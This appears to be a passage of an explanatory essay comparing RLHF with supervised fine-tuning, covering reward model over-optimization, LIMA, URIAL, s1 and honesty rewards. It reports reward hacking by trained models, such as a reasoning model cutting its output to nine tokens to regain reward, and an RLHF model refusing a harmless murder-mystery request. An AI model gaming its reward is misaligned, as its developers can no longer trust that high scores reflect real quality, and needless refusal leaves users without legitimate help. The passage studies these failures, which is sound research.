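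Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The starting model's average gold score is set to zero, so $R$ is the real improvement. The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gains and the $\beta$ terms how quickly they wear off. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop and the improvement at that point:

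$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

Suppose that for best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The improvement peaks at 0.45 when $d = 1.5$, or about 25 samples. By $d = 3$, or about 22,000 samples, the improvement is gone. If a better reward model halves $\beta$ to 0.1, the peak moves to about 22,000 samples, and the improvement there is 0.9.

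Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For RL, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore gave a higher and later peak. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Going over the same data four times made no difference, unlike a fourfold increase in data.

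A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any faster. The model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

These results support Karpathy's claim that RLHF has to stop early, but not any fixed number of steps, because the limit depends on the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always make the reward model larger, because they usually build it from a language model that has already gone through expensive pretraining.

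The two reasons in Karpathy's post also correspond roughly to two parts of the formulas. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both follow bell curves, and quality has twice the variance of the noise. Answers that score 3 points higher are then 2 points better in true quality on average. The other point comes from noise, but higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to $\alpha$.

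Noise like this can't explain why answers eventually get worse. The paper attributes most of the decline, and the $\beta$ term, to reward models failing on text unlike their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep raising its score as answers grow absurdly long. This failure is close to Karpathy's second reason and supports his view that it is the more serious one.

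One of the riddles in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single questions can be erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

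A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their method also can't detect faults in the gold model. If labelers reward answers that only seem right, a gold model trained on their choices will too, so over-optimization in practice could be worse than these curves suggest.

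### When people judge the answers

Stiennon and colleagues had already measured a version of the curve with human labelers. They trained several policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with different KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, even as the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model tended to predict the opposite of what people preferred.

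The most heavily optimized policy produced output nearly as strange as a repeated "the". Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts used much the same wording and ended with a misspelled plea for help. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

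The policies that Stiennon and colleagues recommended were far from this point. Labelers gave 45% of the summaries from the larger RLHF model the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written summaries. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, was a much worse target. When the researchers optimized for it using best-of-$n$, summary quality peaked sooner and at a considerably lower level than with any of their learned rewards.

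### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly might not solve the problem. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of three answers. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers the same way, so they are equally accurate. But the highest and lowest scores differ from the average by 0.5 in the first model and by only 0.01 in the second, so a policy gradient method that compares each score with the average learns much more slowly from the second.

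Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores reward variance. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which grows with the inverse cube root of the variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this bound tenfold. Best-of-$n$ doesn't have this problem because it picks the top answer, which depends only on the ranking.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. They compressed the true scores to make a reward model that was perfectly accurate but had little variance. It improved the language model more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the language model's own answers correctly.

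For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of these flawed reward models worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, progress under the flawed rewards stopped sooner and could reverse. Karpathy is therefore right about long runs, but RLHF normally uses short ones, where a misleading reward can work better than the true one.

Razin and colleagues also found that some reward models did well on a standard set of answers but poorly on answers from the model in training. Training with these reward models worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting new labels as the model changes.

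### How much fresh labels help

Karpathy writes that developers can add the bad answers to the reward model's training data, but that the policy will then learn other bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula gives a more hopeful estimate. If developers divide training into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

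The peak is then $k$ times as far from the starting model and $k$ times as high, as if each round repeated the first one's gain. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of labelers. After one round, the true score fell below zero when the policy was pushed far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

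The best approach kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training a policy that had already learned to exploit its reward model, the policy didn't recover. Karpathy is right that fresh labels don't remove this problem, but they reduced it substantially. The experiments used very small models, and larger reward models did better.

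### Is the reward at fault, or the algorithm?

Over-optimization also occurs outside RL. Best-of-$n$, for example, over-optimizes without training the language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. So over-optimization in RLHF can't show that RLHF isn't RL.

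If anything, this failure makes RLHF look more like RL. The simulated robot that Irpan described, which pushed itself along on its back, also exploited its reward, and people had written that reward by hand. A model that only imitates examples has no reward to exploit, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking, the general name for exploiting flaws in a reward, among the concerns that set RLHF apart from supervised fine-tuning.

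A defender of RLHF can add that the poor reward comes from the task. Go has a quick, exact test of success, and summarizing doesn't. PPO trained OpenAI Five to beat the Dota 2 world champions, so the algorithm is capable enough when the reward is good. This defends the algorithm fairly, but Karpathy is comparing whole training methods, and he also blames the reward. His post counts against RLHF being real RL only if real RL requires a reward that is the true goal.

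That requirement would exclude much other RL too, since most designed rewards are stand-ins. For example, OpenAI Five earned points for collecting resources. Even a reward based on answers that software can check may not cover everything the developers want. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about which of two research ideas would do better, with rewards for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, its reasoning grew very long and its reward collapsed. It then learned to skip the reasoning and write only nine tokens, which brought the reward back. The paper calls this reward hacking, although it might not matter to someone who wanted only the predictions.

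Rewards differ in how much optimization they can withstand. A Go program can be trained to win without limit, because a program that wins more often is a better player, whatever its moves look like. A reward model can withstand only a limited amount of optimization, though more if it is larger or has fresher data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to both improve the reward and limit how hard they optimize it, because gentler training doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and even a better-shaped reward fails under unlimited training.

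Karpathy also concedes that RLHF has an advantage his thought experiment leaves out. Choosing the best of several poems about paperclips is easier than writing a good one. The backflipping robot of 2017 is a more extreme case, because nobody could easily have demonstrated the flip by controlling its joints. Human judgments can therefore train a model to do better than its labelers could themselves, at least while the labelers can still tell which answer is better.

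### Had anyone shown "actual" RL on a language model?

Karpathy said nobody had convincingly shown "actual" RL on a language model, but he limited the claim to "production-grade" work "in an open domain, at scale". That was a fair reading of the public evidence in August 2024. DeepSeekMath was already out, but it was small, covered only mathematics and relied on a learned reward.

Karpathy's point about scale was soon out of date. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 the following month, and must already have been training it when he wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described RL on a 660-billion-parameter model, which used 512 specialized chips for about 198 hours. The rewards came from rules instead of human opinions.

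Karpathy's argument about open domains held up better. He had asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article, answering a vague question about installing software, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can check much of the code rewriting, but not the other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated to cover R1, explains that R1's developers kept learned reward models out of the main RL stage to prevent reward hacking, then used them in the final stage for helpfulness and safety. Even in that stage, they found that a model could exploit the helpfulness reward and get worse at complex reasoning.

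## Whether good instruction data makes RLHF unnecessary

Karpathy thought RLHF was useful even though he barely counted it as RL, but other researchers have asked whether language models need it at all. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler and cheaper, and with good enough examples it might produce an equally good assistant. In 2023 a team at Meta used only 1,000 examples to fine-tune a model that did surprisingly well against commercial chatbots, though this result supports some claims about RLHF much better than others.

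### What RLHF added to InstructGPT

The usual case for RLHF starts with InstructGPT, because OpenAI compared versions of GPT-3 with and without the RL stage. The supervised version was trained only on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The RLHF version started from a supervised model of this kind and was then trained with PPO, using a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest RLHF model to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. People who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just been fitted to the tastes of its own labelers.

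Fine-tuning the largest model on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, training the RLHF model took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. RL used about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Labelers preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The comparison isn't quite fair to supervised learning, though, because the RLHF model benefited from all the example answers plus a large set of human rankings. OpenAI didn't report what would have happened if the labelers had spent the same time writing more examples. So the 73% shows that rankings and RL together helped, but not how much of the improvement came from RL.

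More instruction data did not by itself produce a better model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the supervised model trained on 13,000 prompts only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result raised the question of how few well-chosen examples would be enough.

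### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, using the ordinary supervised loss and no reward model or RL.

| Source of examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology questions | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other questions | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Reddit's forum for story prompts | 150 |
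| Written by the researchers | 200 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of tasks | 50 |

The researchers selected LIMA's training examples carefully. For instance, they took the top answer to a highly rated Stack Exchange question only if users had given it a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. So LIMA used human preferences, in the form of users' votes, to choose examples but not to train a reward model.

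Zhou and colleagues were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which "alignment" means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment mainly shows it which of the many formats it has already seen to use when answering people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

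Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts:

| Other model | LIMA equal or better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic, trained with RL from AI feedback) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 43% | 57% |

LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that a language model generated.

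The middle column overstates LIMA's performance because it includes ties. Against Claude, LIMA won outright only 24% of the time. Workers chose a tie when they thought neither answer was significantly better, so tied answers weren't necessarily equally good. LIMA lost to GPT-4 57% of the time, but GPT-4 was the best model available, so that is hardly a failure for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

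A more serious problem is that all four commercial models had different base models from LIMA, so differences in pretraining might explain both LIMA's win over DaVinci003 and its loss to GPT-4. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with RLHF would have required training LLaMA 65B both ways, which Zhou and colleagues didn't do. They also relied on judgments of whole answers and reported no standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding.

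A model can also do well on average and still be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half of them excellent, but six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA answered safely 80% of the time. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Developers use RLHF partly to make such answers rarer, and average preferences are a poor measure of how well it does that. The researchers acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

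Zhou and colleagues also looked into why so few examples had worked, using a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 quality-filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filtered answers also worked better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all explain how to do something. They took this as a sign that variety matters, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the grade.

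Their test of conversation is the most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis. Each of the 1,000 examples had only one exchange, and in six of ten live conversations LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 example conversations and trained again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. A model could hardly learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples alone, so it must already have had most of the ability.

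LIMA is therefore good evidence that a little data can teach a base model to behave like an assistant. It is much weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning can equal RLHF, because no comparison held the base model fixed. People sometimes conclude more broadly that a good assistant needs no RL-trained model anywhere in its history. LIMA supports this fairly well, because people wrote its examples and its base model had only been pretrained. Many later experiments that seem to repeat its success don't meet both conditions.

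### Getting an assistant from a prompt

If assistant training mostly teaches a format, it should change few of the words in an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, answered 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and partial answer, and looked up where it ranked the token the chat model had picked.

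The base model gave the chat model's token the highest probability 77.7% of the time, and ranked it among the top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The base model would usually have picked the same words to convey facts. The two models differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on.

These figures understate the change, because the base model is given the chat model's preceding words when it predicts each token. A base model may continue an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The" much as an assistant would, but it might never have begun that way. If 5% to 7% of the tokens fall outside the base model's top three, a 250-token answer contains about 12 to 18 such tokens, and even one can matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" may separate a refusal from harmful instructions.

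Lin and colleagues then tried a method that needs no training, called URIAL. It puts general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, in front of the user's question. GPT-4 scored qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy from 1 to 5 in answers to 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to another 200. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
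|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

This comparison is better than LIMA's because each row uses a single base model. The prompt alone closed most of the gap, and on the two stronger base models it scored slightly higher. Using eight examples instead of three raised the small Llama model's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97, almost the same as the RLHF version's 5.00. RLHF also had drawbacks, such as the larger Llama chat model refusing to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery.

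But the researchers wrote their example answers in a style they had noticed in ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. They suspected that ChatGPT had learned to use lists from a reward model trained on human feedback. If they were right, the prompt passed on some of what ChatGPT had learned through RLHF. The judge was a third model, also trained with RLHF. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL for every task. They found the open models they tested weak at coding and mathematics, and expected that such tasks would still need training.

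### Whether fine-tuning adds more than style

Judges who read whole answers can mistake style for quality. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built several such models from GPT-2 and LLaMA, using up to 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and coding, the models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse.

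In one example, a user asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and was mostly right. The imitation model used the same layout but got almost everything wrong, including the claim that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it uses no critic at all. A crowd worker without a background in RL could not easily have spotted the errors.

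This casts doubt on LIMA's human comparisons, but it fits the hypothesis behind them. If knowledge comes from pretraining, a small model shouldn't gain ChatGPT's knowledge by copying its answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should work on better base models. Narrow imitation did work, however. When they trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one test, accuracy on that test rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's.

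In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. So when ChatGPT's helpfulness grades stopped rising in the LIMA experiments, the models may still have been improving in ways that the grades didn't measure.

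Raghavendra and colleagues also increased the number of examples, up to 7,500 for mathematics. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This can't go on forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it held over the range they tested. Mistakes in format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the examples increased.

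In a last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models on 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended. One was the base model, and the other had first been fine-tuned on examples of answering questions in several steps, which contained no newer information. The researchers then asked questions that took one step more than the training examples. For example, after teaching a model that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, they asked who the father of the artist with that year's most streamed song was. The base model got 37% of these questions right and the other model 55%. So fine-tuning had taught the models some facts, and earlier fine-tuning on reasoning had made those facts more usable.

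These results count against the idea that a handful of examples is always enough. They don't show that RL is needed, because all of the training was supervised. Defenders of the hypothesis can still argue that the extra mathematics examples only made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a base model to have an ability that it rarely shows.

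*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) proposed calling a change superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer can produce it. By this test, making a model safer and less toxic was mostly superficial, but gains in mathematics and factual accuracy were not. The test is somewhat arbitrary, though, because a model could already have an ability that adjusting the output layer alone wouldn't bring out.

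Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure instead how much information it takes to get a given score out of a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \;=\; \min_P \,\{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

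Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, whose lengths are upper limits on the shortest length.

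The three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of text, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and larger ones hardly improved on that. Since a short program was enough for most of the score and the rest took a much longer one, LIMA's success is compatible with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

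Developers' own post-training shortened the programs and could also raise the best score that the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training raised that score on a mathematics test from 58.4% to 82.8%, even though the researchers had allowed programs of several gigabytes for the pretrained version. The post-training data included the test's training problems, which may explain part of the rise.

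The measure also can't show whether RL is needed, because it counts only the length of the finished program and not the work of finding it. A long RL run could in principle produce a change that fits in a few kilobytes, and a developer with no other way to find that change would still need RL.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

John Schulman of OpenAI argued in a 2023 talk that imitation has a built-in fault that even good data can't easily fix, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote up and extended the argument. Goldberg had wondered why anyone would choose RL when learning from examples is much easier. He was unconvinced by the common explanation that imitation penalizes a model for wording a correct response differently, since supervised fine-tuning works well in practice. He gave more weight to the fact that RL can penalize wrong responses, whereas examples only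 show correct ones.

Schulman's argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. Suppose a training example pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". If the model already connects the two, training makes it better at stating facts it knows. If it doesn't, it might memorize this answer, which does little harm. But developers want models to generalize from their examples, and the natural generalization here, even though the example is true, is to make up a plausible location whenever someone asks about a town the model doesn't know.

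Adding examples with the answer "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because the people who write them don't know which facts the model has learned. A labeler may write "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered. Copying a stronger model's answers is also unreliable, because the two models have learned different facts. The stronger model may answer a question the weaker one can't, or respond "I don't know" to one the weaker model could answer.

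A reward can depend on the model's own answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a simple scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points from answering, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If $\lambda$ is 100, it should answer only when it is about 99% sure. Nobody needs to know in advance which facts the model knows. But if $\lambda$ is 0, as in much training on checkable answers, a wild guess scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. RL therefore teaches honesty about uncertainty only if a wrong answer scores lower than admitting ignorance.

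Goldberg also noted that RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so he suggested teaching the phrase with supervised examples first. Another difficulty he saw was that a model might learn to overuse it. His definition of RL was broader than most and included any method that scores a model's own answers.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the first half of the argument. The researchers asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. The model never correctly answered the question about Benedict, and its guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

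The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. After brief training on unknown facts alone, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the base model had reliably gotten right. By the time it had learned all the unknown facts, this had fallen to 55.8%. One possible reason is that newly learned names become more probable even in contexts where they don't belong, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later evidence of this.

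This supports Schulman's warning about imitation, but Gekhman and colleagues also found two ways to avoid the problem without RL. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data also worked. The researchers measured only how many answers were right, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to say that it doesn't know.

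Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this with both kinds of training in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They used PPO to train Llama 2 7B on questions, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, since a guess was at least sometimes right. When it scored 0, the model increasingly declined to answer them. By the same arithmetic as before, answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only above 60% confidence.

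Supervised fine-tuning could teach the same behavior. The researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know" and kept the correct answers to the others. The model then answered familiar questions and declined unfamiliar ones. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model's refusals did not depend on how familiar a question was.

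So Goldberg was wrong that developers must use RL in the usual sense. But to find out which questions were unfamiliar, Kang and colleagues had the pretrained model answer each one 12 times and counted its mistakes. The supervised data worked because it contained information about what this particular model could answer. People who had never tested the model couldn't have included that information, however carefully they wrote the dataset. The argument does show that the model's own answers need checking. Developers can then use the results as rewards or to write better examples, and both come close to RL, at least by Goldberg's broad definition.

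Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made up information on tasks such as summarizing, where the prompt supplies the facts. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This result is sometimes cited as evidence that RLHF is needed, but Goldberg thinks supervised learning works well for such tasks.

Long answers are harder because they can mix facts the model learned with ones it didn't. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues used RL with a reward model that scored factual accuracy. The reward model could also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and this did the most harm when it scored false statements too highly. RL with a reward model trained to score unfamiliar subjects cautiously produced answers that were more factual than those from standard SFT or RL with an ordinary reward model.

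More recent work has let models decline to answer during RLVR. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. But *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model decline too often early in training. If every answer in a group is a refusal, methods such as GRPO get no training signal from that group. Goldberg was right to worry that models would overuse "I don't know", and the concern applies to RL as much as to supervised learning.

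### Reasoning from a thousand examples

The argument over LIMA came up again in 2025, this time about reasoning. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 without explaining how it trained the model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They collected 1,000 questions with written-out chains of reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set with no RL. *LIMO* (2025) made a similar "less is more" case for reasoning with another small set of examples.

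Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it went on too long, their software cut it off and made it answer. If it was about to stop too soon, the software added the word "Wait", and the model carried on, sometimes correcting a mistake. The model, s1-32B, beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which is only two more problems out of 30.

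*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained weights. That may be right, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach competition mathematics from nothing. But s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in that later training.

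The reasoning in the examples also came from somewhere. Google's Gemini wrote it for the original s1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and in a later version, s1.1, the researchers replaced it with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. R1 had learned to reason largely through RL. The small-data experiments therefore differ in how much they owe to other trained models:

| Experiment | Starting model | Who or what produced the examples |
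|---|---|---|
| LIMA | Base model | People |
| URIAL | Base model, left unchanged | Researchers, partly following ChatGPT's style |
| Gudibande and colleagues | Base models | Mostly ChatGPT |
| s1 | Instruction-tuned model | Gemini |
| s1.1 | Qwen models | DeepSeek-R1 |

Someone could likewise train a Go program on recorded games by AlphaZero. It might play very well without any RL of its own, but the games would exist only because AlphaZero had learned good moves through RL. *Decision Transformer* also relied on RL agents for its Atari data. Copying R1's solutions could be the sensible choice for a developer who can get them cheaply, but their origin in RL matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the first strong reasoning model could have come from supervised learning alone.

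A better test would start from a base model and use only reasoning written by people or produced by a model trained without RL. Raghavendra and colleagues partly met these conditions in their GSM8K experiments, which started from base models and used training solutions from an older public dataset. Their models improved steadily with more examples, but GSM8K's grade-school problems are far easier than those used to compare s1 with o1.

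*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggests that supervised training and RL teach a model different things. In experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, a minimal amount of supervised training was enough to teach the model how to lay out its answers, and RL then improved its reasoning. Larger models might need even less supervised training before RL can start, though the study tested only this one.

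## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

LIMA and s1 did not include a copy of the same model trained with RL, so they could not show what RL would have added. Other experiments train copies of one model on the same task or the same human choices, but with different methods. RL usually performs better, but its advantage shrinks or disappears when the supervised copy gets better data. The RL algorithm itself also seems to matter less than training the model on answers it has just generated.

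### Why a reward model can help

Developers can train a language model directly on recorded human choices, as DPO does. RLHF instead fits a reward model to those choices and uses it to score new answers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF should ever work better than direct training. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the recorded choices, so it can lose information but can't add any. Sampling new answers adds none either, because no person judges them.

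Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning provably leads to the same policy as training directly on people's choices, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rankings and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however few choices people recorded.

Training a reward model first does help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and used the DPO loss for both the offline and online models so that the loss couldn't explain a difference. They trained the offline model directly on the recorded human choices. For the online model, they first trained a reward model on the same choices, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new training pair.

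The online model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of human data. Training on the recorded choices a second time didn't close the gap. But a round of online training with no new human choices improved even a model already trained with offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Song (2024) had argued in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods need more varied preference data, because recorded pairs cover few of the answers a model could write and DPO does little to control the rest. Song keeps DPO's loss for the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled answers, which works better than DPO alone. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage matters, but the penalty doesn't close the whole gap, and both of their own methods used the same kind of regularization.

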